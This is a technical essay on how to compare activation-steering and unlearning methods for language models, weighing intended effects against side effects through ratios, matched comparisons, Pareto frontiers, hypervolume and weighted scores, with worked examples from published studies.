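They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, and looked for three kinds of damage. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of math problems and a fluency test. They also checked whether the steered model still refused ordinary harmful requests, and whether it still refused them when given an adversarial prompt designed to get around its training. They reported each side effect as a plain change from the unsteered model, much as *SteeringSafety* leaves its measure of drift unnormalized.

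Most of the methods reduced over-refusal. General ability declined significantly in only one combination of method and model, and refusal of ordinary harmful requests held up in most cases, with a few losses of 7 to 10 points. But resistance to adversarial prompts fell in all four models, even though the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

One result shows how a ratio could mislead here. Partial orthogonalization removes the part of the steering direction that overlaps with the direction for genuine refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raised compliance with harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 68% to 96%. Scores for general knowledge, math, fluency and safety on ordinary harmful requests all stayed level or rose slightly. These checks showed no damage, so $R$ would have been as good as it could be, even though the model had become significantly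 less robust.

A table of raw side effects would also have missed this if nobody had run the adversarial test, but a table has a column for each check, so a reader can notice that one is missing. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier works on steering and found none that had tested whether safety held up under adversarial prompts. A single $R$ also requires a single $C$, and averaging a serious loss with four harmless results makes the loss look small.

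### Where raw numbers fall short

Raw numbers work well for deciding whether to release a particular model, because its users will get the intervention at the strength tested, but they are much less useful for deciding which method is better. In the chatbot example, B may have prevented so few harmful answers only because it ran at low strength. If its side effect grows in proportion to its intended effect, running B strongly enough to prevent 80 harmful answers a day would add 0.8 percentage points of over-refusal, or 7,992 wrongful refusals a day. That is about 2,000 fewer than A, so a developer who rejected B because of its first result would have given up the better method.

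Goyal and Daumé's results have the same problem. For each method, they tried five steering coefficients and chose the one with the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. This left the methods with unequal intended effects. The methods that reduced over-refusal the most also tended to lose the most robustness, so ranking by raw damage would favor the methods that reduced over-refusal the least. Partial orthogonalization generally had moderate benefits and smaller losses, which could mean it is more precise or was just weaker.

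In Llama-3.2-3B, however, partial orthogonalization had the same intended effect as another method, ReFT-r1. Both raised compliance with the alarming-sounding requests by 28 points. ReFT-r1 reduced safety on ordinary harmful requests by 7 points, while partial orthogonalization raised it by 1. The size of the intended effect can't explain that gap, so partial orthogonalization does better here on the raw numbers.

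## The case for comparing methods at equal effect or equal damage

Partial orthogonalization and ReFT-r1 happened to reduce over-refusal by the same amount, so their side effects were easy to compare. A matched comparison deliberately makes methods equal on either the intended effect or the side effect, then compares them on the other.

Matching methods at equal effect or equal damage controls for their strength, as dividing side effects by intended effects does, but it doesn't require the two to grow in proportion. It also leaves the result in ordinary units, such as points of ability lost. However, researchers need a way to adjust each method's strength, and they usually have to test several settings.

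### Unlearning with control

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, developed a matching procedure called unlearning with control. They tested it on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. They took versions of Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B that had learned this material and used several methods to make them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of it.

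Their measure of knowledge is extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model has to see before it can complete the rest word for word. A score near 1 means that it needs almost none of the answer, and a score near 0 means that it needs nearly all of it. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B when the forget set was 5% of the data:

| | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
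|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.774 | 0.828 |
| Gradient ascent, full strength | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO, full strength | 0.089 | 0.499 |
| Gradient ascent, calibrated | 0.703 | 0.778 |
| NPO, calibrated | 0.110 | 0.721 |

At full strength, gradient ascent erased the forget set completely, but it also erased everything else. NPO left a trace of the forget set and kept 60% of the retain score. Ranking the two methods therefore requires deciding how much removal matters relative to retention.

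The procedure weakens each unlearned model after training, by mixing its weights with those of the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the mixture is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ the fully unlearned one. The researchers look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture keeps a chosen share of the original retain score, 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. They use binary search, starting at 0.5, then trying 0.75 if that mixture keeps enough or 0.25 if it doesn't, and so on. The search works because the retain and forget scores both generally fall as $\alpha$ rises. They then compare how much forget-set knowledge remains in each mixture.

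Wang and colleagues considered adjusting each method's settings instead of mixing. They found the models were very sensitive to these settings, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore the retention they wanted. Each attempt also required another training run, which mixing does not.

After calibration, NPO clearly does better than gradient ascent in this example. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that a usable mixture had to consist largely of the original model's behavior, including most of its forget-set knowledge. Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a similar comparison and conclude from it that NPO is better overall.

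Wang and colleagues' full results are less favorable to NPO. Across two models and three sizes of forget set, NPO left less knowledge than gradient ascent in only three of six comparisons. It left less in five of six when the questions and answers were reworded. They suspect that gradient ascent's better results on the original wording came from overfitting.

The two methods were also only loosely matched. In the table, gradient ascent kept 94% of the original retain score, while NPO kept 87%, which is below the 90% floor, so NPO could forget more by giving up more of its retain score. This version of NPO also included a training term that protects the retain set, which plain gradient ascent lacked. With a similar term added, gradient ascent had a calibrated forget score of 0.095, slightly better than NPO's, so most of the gap between the two methods in this example may come from the protective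 term.

### Retention thresholds in later studies

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, used the same calibration to test an add-on for unlearning methods. Whenever a training update would make the model worse on the retain set, GRU removes the part of the update that conflicts with retention. The researchers calibrated Phi-1.5 to keep 85%, 90% or 95% of its original utility, which is a combined score for performance on material outside the forget set. They then measured forget quality, which compares the model's responses with those of a model that never saw the forget set. The scores are logarithms, so 0 is ideal, and Phi-1.5 started at −28.8. These are the results for the 5% forget set:

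| Method | 85% of utility kept | 90% kept | 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −22.0 | −28.1 | −28.1 |
| Gradient ascent with GRU | −8.6 | −15.2 | −18.8 |
| NPO | −15.7 | −20.1 | −25.0 |
| NPO with GRU | −9.5 | −12.9 | −14.0 |

GRU improved both methods at every threshold, and did so again with a 10% forget set, so the evidence for GRU doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The best combination does depend on the threshold, since gradient ascent with GRU was slightly ahead at 85%, but NPO with GRU was ahead at 90% and 95%.

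Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tested how well a model resists someone who later fine-tunes it on forbidden material. They calibrated every model in their main comparison to at least 95% of the reference model's utility, then left utility out of the results tables. This let them report three measures of resistance without weighing each one against lost ability. However, 95% is a minimum, so readers of those tables couldn't tell if one model had kept 95% and another 99%.

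### Steering at a fixed KL divergence

Steering has no weights to mix, but researchers can adjust the coefficient until each direction disturbs the model equally. A common measure of the disturbance is the KL divergence. If $p(v)$ is the original model's probability for the next token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the steered model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. The divergence is 0.020 if steering changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%, and 0.087 if it changes them to 70% and 30%.

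Doubling the shift in probability has produced about four times the divergence. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no steering, so for small changes it rises with the square of the steering coefficient. The intended effect of weak steering usually rises in proportion to the coefficient. With KL divergence as $C$, doubling the coefficient therefore roughly doubles the normalized side effect $R$. Comparing methods at a fixed divergence avoids this problem.

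*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* applies this method to truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For each concept, the researchers tested a range of directions, from ones that were good at detecting the concept in the model's internal activity to the mean difference, which is the average activity on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. They measured the side effect, $K$, as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences.

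They couldn't set $K$ directly, so they ran each direction at six coefficients and found the two whose divergences, $K_1$ and $K_2$, lay on either side of the chosen budget $\kappa_0$. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the intended effects at those coefficients, the estimated effect at the budget is

$$S(\kappa_0) = S_1 + (S_2 - S_1)\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}-\sqrt{K_1}}{\sqrt{K_2}-\sqrt{K_1}}$$

The square roots are there because $\sqrt{K}$, like the intended effect, grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient. A graph of $S$ against $\sqrt{K}$ is therefore close to a straight line, which makes interpolating between two measured points safer.

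At equal divergence, the direction that best detected truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. The divergences were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028, or about the effect of changing a 50–50 choice to 53–47. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison at a quarter to four times the original divergence. For both concepts in all three models, the strongest steering direction stayed in the half of the range nearer the mean difference.

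In another experiment, they steered models toward saying "I don't know", which prevents some wrong answers but also suppresses some correct ones. Steering LLaMA-3.1-8B on every question turned 44.4% of its uncertain wrong answers into abstentions and lost 7.5% of its correct answers. Steering only on questions that a detector flagged turned 28.9% into abstentions and lost 2.5%. $R$ is 0.17 without the detector and 0.09 with it, but most of this roughly twofold difference came from steering strength. When the researchers matched the damage by weakening the unselective steering until it also lost 2.5% of correct answers, it still turned 24.9% of the uncertain wrong answers into abstentions, about 4 points less than with the detector.

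The researchers also warn that equal divergence on neutral sentences need not mean equal disruption of the task. They tried a form of steering that rotates the model's internal state instead of adding to it, and whose strength varies with the text. In two models, some directions triggered it two to ten times more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral sentences, so those directions got a larger intervention for the same measured side effect.

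### Matching the intended effect

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, instead equalized a measure of the intended effect. Their concept score measures how closely the model's internal state points in the steering direction, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same direction). Some methods set this score directly for every token. For the others, the researchers ran a binary search over the steering strength until the average score reached the same target, such as 0.5.

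Adding a steering vector turns a model's internal state toward the concept and usually changes the state's length too. Some newer methods only rotate the state, on the theory that keeping its length fixed protects the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva separated these two effects and found, across seven models, that strong steering worked better with a modest increase in length. At the same concept score, the increase reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the target behavior.

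The concept score is only a proxy for $E$, because it measures the model's internal state and not what the model writes. Two methods with the same average score could still produce different amounts of the target behavior. This matters less for the result on length, because the researchers also measured the behavior and it hardly changed.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared steering schedules for diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. The usual schedule steers equally at every step. Their adaptive schedule steers hardest at the steps where the target attribute is forming. In one model, a passage's topic was half formed after 2% of the steps and its sentiment after 23%. They report that adaptive steering reduces text quality less than uniform steering when both produce the target attribute to the same degree.

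Their mathematical analysis instead holds the cost fixed and compares effects. It assumes that each step's effect is proportional to the strength of the steering and its cost to the square of that strength. The best schedule then produces $\rho$ times as much effect as uniform steering for the same total cost. Dividing the best schedule's strength by $\rho$ gives it the same effect as uniform steering and divides its cost by $\rho^2$. If $\rho$ is 1.5, the best schedule has 50% more effect at equal cost, or 44% of the cost at equal effect. Under these assumptions, matching on cost and matching on effect favor the same schedule at every level.

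### Why the two kinds of matching can disagree

Outside such idealized models, one method can do better than another at equal effect but worse at equal damage. Suppose, for the invented methods A and B from before, that A's damage is always a fifth of the knowledge it removes, while B's damage grows with the square of the amount it removes.

| | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
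| Damage when each removes 10 points | 2 points | 1 point | B |
| Removal when each does 8 points of damage | 40 points | 28 points | A |

Both results are correct. B is better for removals of less than 20 points and A is better for larger ones, and the two rows fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If the second row had used 1 point of damage instead of 8, B would have been better there too, removing 10 points to A's 5. So when damage rises steadily with effect, a conflict between the two kinds of matching means that the two comparisons fall in different parts of the range.

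Measurement error can also make comparisons at equal effect and equal damage give conflicting results. If damage barely rises as the intended effect grows, two methods will have almost the same damage at any matched effect, and a small error in measuring damage can decide which one wins. At matched damage, the same error can change the estimated effect a lot. A count of wins across many tasks is especially vulnerable because it gives a negligible win the same weight as a large one.

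Whether to compare methods at equal effect or equal damage depends on the decision. A developer who has to remove a certain amount of hazardous knowledge should compare the damage each method does when it removes that amount. If the developer instead can't accept more than a 2-point loss of general ability, they should compare how much hazardous knowledge each method removes at that loss.

### Problems with matching

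Mixing weights may not reproduce a weaker run of the same method. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent with a protective term at several learning rates and calibrated each result by mixing weights. In Llama-2-7B with the 5% forget set, the forget score was 0.10 at the middle learning rate, 0.54 at a rate ten times higher, and 0.41 at a rate ten times lower, although all three mixtures kept between 87% and 89% of the retain score. Training for three passes through the data instead of five gave a forget score of 0.005, with slightly better retention.

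The starting strength mattered much more than we would expect if mixing only turned down the strength. This is likely because training follows a curved path through the possible weights, while mixing moves in a straight line between the two ends of that path. The calibrated score therefore depends on how well the researchers tuned the original run. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings of most of the methods they compared, but a team that tunes its own method more carefully than the others could win a matched comparison for that reason alone.

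Some methods also can't reach the matched level. In its rotation experiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* left the sentiment comparisons undefined for two of the three models because steering couldn't produce the required KL divergence. Mixing has a similar limit because it can only weaken the unlearning. When Wang and colleagues lowered the retention floor for Llama-2-7B to 40%, gradient ascent fell to 42% of the original retain score, but NPO still had 65%. NPO had kept about 60% at full strength, so no mixture was likely to bring it close to 40%. The comparison was therefore unmatched, and it favored gradient ascent, which did more damage and left less forget-set knowledge.

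Finally, the choice of level can change which method does best. With the floor at 60%, gradient ascent left a forget score of 0.16 and NPO left 0.28. With the floor at 90%, gradient ascent left 0.70 and NPO 0.12. Wang and colleagues write that the ranking stayed the same at every floor they tried, but in these figures it reversed. Part of the reversal may be noise, since NPO should not have forgotten more under the stricter floor. The 90% result is more useful, because few developers would release a model that had lost 40% of its other knowledge. Testing several levels exposes reversals like this, and with enough levels a matched comparison becomes a full trade-off curve.

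## The case for comparing whole trade-off curves

A comparison matched at one level of intended effect may not hold at another, as happened with gradient ascent and NPO. Researchers can avoid picking a level by running each method at many strengths and comparing the full curves. Readers can then see whether side effects grow in proportion to the intended effect and compare the methods at the level they need.

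### Sweeping the strength

Researchers choose several strengths, run the method at each one, and plot the intended effect on the horizontal axis and the side effect on the vertical axis. The unmodified model sits at the origin, and good operating points lie toward the lower right. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier.

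Suppose researchers run the invented methods A and B from earlier, A at four strengths and B at five. Damage grows in proportion to the amount removed for A, and with the square of that amount for B.

| Operating point | Knowledge removed ($E$) | Ability lost ($C$) | $R$ | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | No, B1 and B2 dominate it |
| A2 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | No, B3 dominates it |
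| A3 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | Yes |
| A4 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | Yes |
| B1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B2 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
| B3 | 15 | 2.25 | 0.15 | Yes |
| B4 | 25 | 6.25 | 0.25 | No, A3 dominates it |
| B5 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | No, A4 dominates it |

The curves cross at 20 points of removal, so neither method is better at every level of removal. The frontier consists of B's three weakest runs and A's two strongest.

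### The ratio as a slope

Because $R$ divides $C$ by $E$, it is the slope of the line from the origin to one operating point. All of A's runs lie on the same line, so an $R$ of 0.20 describes its whole curve, but B's five runs lie on five different lines. Even with correct measurements, a paper that reported only B3 would rank B ahead of A, and a paper that reported only B4 would rank A ahead.

$R$ is also an average, so it doesn't show how much damage removing the next point will do. A developer deciding whether to turn up the strength needs that marginal rate, which is the slope of the curve. At B2, B has done 0.1 points of damage for each point removed, but removing the next point will do about 0.2, the same as A at every level. B's total damage stays below A's until 20 points have been removed, but its advantage on each further point ends at 10.

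### Twenty-three steering methods

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a test suite built around trade-off curves. They tested 19 activation steering methods, two forms of prompting and two forms of fine-tuning on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions, for up to 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini graded how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The intended effect is the rise in this grade.

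The suite has 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect, eleven measure side effects, and the other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The side-effect metrics range from mathematics and social bias to over-refusal, and include two more grades from GPT-4o-mini, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. To combine them, the researchers divided each loss by the range of its metric and took the average:

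$$C = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on metric } j}{s_j}$$

The range $s_j$ is 2 for fluency and relevance and 1 for every other metric. A composite side effect of 0.10 therefore means that the metrics fall by an average of 10% of their ranges.

The main baseline was a prompt, a short instruction that another language model wrote for each concept and the researchers placed before the user's request. No activation steering method, at any strength they tried, had a larger intended effect than this prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. The steering method A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, raised the concept grade by 1.30 points in the larger model, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

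In a smaller English test on the larger model, neither A-PSR nor the prompt dominated the other on concept grade and relevance. A-PSR raised the concept grade by 1.41 points and lowered relevance by 0.20, while the prompt raised the concept grade by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. The prompt can also be applied at only one strength, so a developer who wants the concept to come through more strongly needs another method. Yang and colleagues consider steering useful for that reason. Steering methods that learned their intervention through training generally had better curves than those that calculated a direction from the model's internal activity.

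Weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect. To find out why, the researchers reversed the steering directions in the smaller model. The gains on MMLU disappeared or turned into losses, so the benefit seems to come from the particular concept rather than from any small disturbance. A study that tested only strong steering would have missed this benefit.

Combining side effects into one curve can still hide differences in how methods rank on each. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each side effect, the rankings agreed only partly in the smaller model and better in the larger one. The ranking on refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A method whose side effects look small on average could therefore be a poor choice for a developer who is mainly worried about those refusals.

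Equal weighting is also a choice, so the researchers recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. When the weights were close to equal, or when every combination was equally likely, the prompt remained undominated in at least 99.8% of draws. When a few side effects carried most of the weight, it remained undominated in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The main finding is therefore fairly secure unless a developer cares about very few of the eleven side effects.

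### Pairs that dominance cannot rank

Checking for dominance requires no exchange rate between the two measures, but often neither method dominates the other. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions about a chosen person, such as Stephen King, while still answering similar questions about other people. They compared their method with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. Their main results cover 13 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, each scored separately on target knowledge and neighboring knowledge.

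The original model scored 76.9 on the target and 87.6 on its neighbors. One version of RULE scored 27.7 and 73.7, and NPO with a protective term scored 45.4 and 77.6. Neither dominates the other, because RULE lowered the target score more but NPO kept the neighbor score higher. Across all 13 versions, one version dominates the other in only 13 of the 78 pairs, and eight versions are on the frontier, meaning that no other version dominates them.

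Some dominance rankings mean little. Two variants of RULE differ only in their reinforcement learning algorithm. One scored 27.4 on the target and 73.9 on the neighbors, and the other scored 27.7 and 73.7. The first dominates the second, but the margins are so small that repeating the experiment could easily reverse them.

$R$ would rank every pair, even when the two ratios come from different parts of the range. For example, $R$ is 0.28 for the version of RULE that scores 27.7 on the target and 0.32 for NPO with the protective term. Because these ratios come from different parts of the range, the gap could reflect either the methods or how far each one moved the target score.

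### Areas under the curve

Researchers often rank methods by the area under their trade-off curves. Zhang and colleagues plotted forgetting against retention and took the area under each method's frontier, counting only operating points above a threshold retention score. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 and treated any model below 0.4 as collapsed. RULE had the largest area at every threshold. Gradient ascent and SimNPO had some area at the lower thresholds but none at 0.6 or above.

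Those zeros seem inconsistent with the paper's main results, where gradient ascent and SimNPO scored 79.8 and 76.5 out of 100 on retention. The curves and the main results may come from different runs. Too few points may also have met the limit, since a single point has no area under it if the calculation only covers the space between points. In either case, the zeros are weak evidence that these methods can't retain 60%.

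Choosing the limit requires a judgment about how much damage is acceptable. With a limit of 0.6, a model that retains 0.59 gets no credit, however much it forgot, while a model that retains 0.61 gets full credit.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, used areas to study whether the way a model learns a fact affects how cleanly researchers can remove it. For gradient ascent, they saved the model after different numbers of training steps. For their other method, task vectors, they trained a copy of the model to memorize the forget set, then subtracted different multiples of the resulting change in weights.

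The compared models started with different amounts of knowledge, so each score is divided by its value before unlearning. Every curve then starts at 1 for both the forget score and the retain score. The area under this curve is called the normalized area, and higher is better. It is 0.5 when the target knowledge and the knowledge meant to be kept disappear at the same rate, and 1 when only the target knowledge disappears.

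In a simple case, the normalized area contains the same information as $R$. Let $x$ be the share of target knowledge that remains, and suppose that the model loses other knowledge at a constant rate $R$, also measured as a share. If $R$ is at most 1 and the sweep continues until the target knowledge is gone, then

$$\text{normalized area} = \int_0^1 \bigl[1 - R(1-x)\bigr]\,dx = 1 - \frac{R}{2}$$

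An area of 0.65 would correspond to an $R$ of 0.7. When the rate varies, the area averages over the whole sweep, while $R$ depends on where the researcher stopped.

Because 0.5 has a fixed meaning, some results are easy to interpret. When models had learned the target facts from passages that also contained facts to keep, gradient ascent had normalized areas between 0.45 and 0.54, so it was destroying both kinds of knowledge about equally fast. Teaching the model several paraphrases of each fact, instead of a single description, usually made unlearning more selective.

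But the researchers also calculated an area from the unnormalized scores, after extending each curve to the same starting point, and this reversed the ranking of the two models in a handful of their 24 settings. In one setting with Llama-3-8B, the model that had learned single descriptions had the better normalized area (0.63 against 0.59), while the model that had learned paraphrases had the better unnormalized area (0.56 against 0.54).

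### Hypervolume

The most widely used area measure in optimization research is the hypervolume indicator. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With two measures this region is an area. If the reference point has intended effect $E_r$ and side effect $C_r$, both worse than the results of interest, then

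$$H(S) = \text{area}\left(\bigcup_{(E,C)\in S} [E_r, E]\times[C, C_r]\right)$$

The hypervolume is the total area covered by the rectangles that stretch from each operating point to the reference point, with overlapping parts counted once. If one set of points dominates another, meaning it is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, it has the larger hypervolume. Changing the units of an axis multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

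The choice of reference point can change which method has the larger hypervolume. For the sweeps of A and B, with the reference at no removal and 10 points of damage, A's hypervolume is 195 and B's is 175, so A ranks higher. With the reference at no removal and 5 points of damage, A's is 40 and B's is 57.5, so B ranks higher. The measurements are the same in both cases, but A's strongest runs lie beyond the second reference point, and *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) notes that points beyond the reference contribute nothing.

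The same paper describes the common approach of pooling the results of every method in a study and setting the reference slightly beyond the worst values on the combined frontier. With a margin of a tenth of the range, A wins by 134 to 127. This rule prevents researchers from choosing a reference that suits their own method, but it makes the result depend on which other methods are in the study. A third method could extend the frontier, move the reference and reverse the order of A and B.

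*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) warns that every indicator of this kind implicitly favors some solution sets over others. Hypervolume favors knee points, beyond which gaining a little more of one benefit means losing a lot of the other. In one of the paper's examples, a set of two knee points has a hypervolume of 71 and a set of three evenly spread points has 45.5, but the evenly spread set scores better on another common indicator. A developer who needs to remove nearly all of some hazardous knowledge has no particular reason to favor knee points.

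Averaging over a sweep is even riskier. The same review gives an example in which every point in one set is dominated by some point in the other, yet the dominated set has the better average on both measures.

### The cost of a sweep

Measuring a full curve multiplies the amount of testing by the number of strengths. In SteerScope, testing one steering method at one strength took about 9,000 written answers and 38,000 multiple-choice questions. SteerScope tested most methods at 14 strengths, which required about 126,000 written answers per method and model. To save money, Yang and colleagues ran the more expensive tests on only 50 concepts, and tested full fine-tuning on only 20.

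Trade-off curves for steering are easy to produce because researchers can change the coefficient without retraining. For unlearning, saved copies from a single training run give a curve over the number of steps, but each new learning rate needs another run. Testing every combination of five values for each of four settings would mean 625 combinations. Most published curves therefore vary only one setting, and a method's best possible frontier may be much better than these curves show.

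Research on fairness offers one way to reduce the training needed to estimate a whole trade-off curve. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) trains a single model that can operate anywhere along the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, then uses it to estimate the entire curve with confidence intervals. An unlearning method could in principle do the same by training one model that can operate across a range of weights on its retain term.

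### Lucky points on the frontier

Every measurement contains some error, and a run that did less damage by luck is more likely to reach the frontier. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting bias when researchers pick the best of $K$ candidates:

$$\text{average overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 14 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.7. If 14 runs all do the same damage and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking run will on average seem about 1.7 points less damaging than it is. The bias shrinks when the true damage differs a lot between runs.

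In SteerScope, most steering methods had 14 chances to produce a good point by luck, while the prompt had one. This should have favored steering, so the finding that no steering method dominated the prompt is stronger evidence than it first appears.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how a frontier can deteriorate on new data. They tried random settings for a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and used one part of a dataset to find the frontier between two kinds of accuracy. When they measured the frontier settings on another part, some now dominated others, so they calculated two hypervolumes, an optimistic one that assumes users pick settings that held up and a pessimistic one that assumes they don't.

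| Settings tried | Hypervolume on the selection data | On new data, pessimistic to optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 to 0.583 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 to 0.627 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 to 0.638 |

Going from 200 to 500 settings improved the frontier on the selection data but worsened the pessimistic result on new data. A theoretical result in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) fits this pattern. With enough data, an estimated frontier comes close to every truly optimal point, but it can also include points that are not close to any optimal point on all measures at once.

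Retesting the selected runs on fresh questions removes much of the bias. Error bars also help if they cover the relevant sources of variation. Yang and colleagues resampled their concepts 5,000 times to get a 95% interval for each point, but these intervals leave out differences between training runs and between repeated answers. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which compares ways to stop a reasoning model early, also gives a separate interval for each point on its frontiers. If 14 separate 95% intervals were independent, the chance that all of them contained their true values would be about 49%.

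Researchers can fix this by widening the intervals. Fourteen intervals at 99.64% each are all correct at least 95% of the time. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) points out that this argument works when researchers choose the settings in advance, but is not directly valid when each setting depends on the previous result. The binary searches in some matched comparisons have that problem, and a sweep over a preset list of strengths avoids it.

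*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides statistical tests for an entire frontier and a way to estimate how far an algorithm is from the frontier's fairest point. The method requires the frontier to be part of the edge of a convex region. The joint frontier of A and B doesn't meet this requirement, because the side effect added per unit of intended effect drops from 0.4 to 0.2 where the curves cross.

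*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a procedure that compares language models until it can identify the frontier with a chosen level of confidence. It excludes a model only if another is strictly better on every measure, so two models that tie on any measure cannot exclude each other. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between models, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many. The two RULE variants differ by only a few tenths of a point, so settling their order would take far more data than the answer is worth to most developers.

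## The case for a single score with a stated exchange rate

A Pareto frontier rules out dominated methods but often leaves several others, and a developer still has to pick one. That choice depends on how much side effect the developer will accept for one more unit of intended effect. Some researchers build that exchange rate into a single score.

### Subtracting the damage

The simplest such score is a weighted difference:

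$$S = \lambda E - C$$

Here $\lambda$ is the exchange rate, the amount of side effect someone would accept for one unit of intended effect. At $\lambda = 0.5$, removing 10 points of hazardous knowledge makes up for losing 5 points of general ability. An intervention that changes nothing scores 0, and one that does more harm than good scores below 0.

When $E$ is positive, $R$ is the exchange rate at which an intervention breaks even, because the weighted difference $S$ is above 0 whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $C/E$. Developers who know their $\lambda$ can therefore use $R$ to decide whether a method is better than nothing, but choosing between two worthwhile methods also depends on how much each one achieves.

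Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used a score of this type to compare eight ways of removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

$$S_{\text{unlearn}} = \frac{(\text{WMDP}_{\text{before}} - \text{WMDP}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{utility}_{\text{before}} - \text{utility}_{\text{after}})}{\text{WMDP}_{\text{before}} - \text{WMDP}_{\text{chance}}}$$

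The numerator is $E - C$, so $\lambda$ is 1. The denominator is the distance from the original model's accuracy to chance, which is the same for every method, so it sets the scale without affecting the ranking. A score of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing about the target and has lost nothing else.

Utility is a weighted average of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval (1/4 each), and MT-Bench, which grades long answers (1/2). MT-Bench counts double because it is the only one that measures fluency. These weights are also exchange rates. A 0.01 drop in WMDP accuracy offsets a 0.04 drop on MMLU, but only a 0.02 drop on MT-Bench.

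The published benchmark scores are enough to calculate $E$, $C$ and $R$ for each method:

| Method | $E$ | $C$ | Published score | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.44 | 0.010 | 0.96 | 0.023 |
| ELM | 0.46 | 0.033 | 0.95 | 0.071 |
| PB&J | 0.39 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.013 |
| RMU | 0.44 | 0.060 | 0.84 | 0.136 |
| RepNoise | 0.41 | 0.058 | 0.78 | 0.140 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.38 | 0.050 | 0.73 | 0.132 |
| Grad Diff | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.17 | 0.839 |
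| TAR | 0.42 | 0.380 | 0.09 | 0.905 |
| Unmodified model | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | undefined |

RR ranks first by difference, and PB&J ranks third. Ranking by $R$ moves PB&J to first, because it did half as much damage as RR while removing nearly as much knowledge. RMU + LAT also rises from sixth to fourth.

But PB&J's lead on $R$ is not reliable. The benchmark scores are rounded to two decimal places, so each could be off by up to 0.005, and a utility loss calculated from them could be off by up to 0.01. The losses of 0.005 and 0.010 are both within that margin. PB&J's true ratio could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.04. Rounding can't explain the 0.11 gap between the published scores of RR and PB&J, but the 0.01 gap between RR and ELM is too small to mean much.

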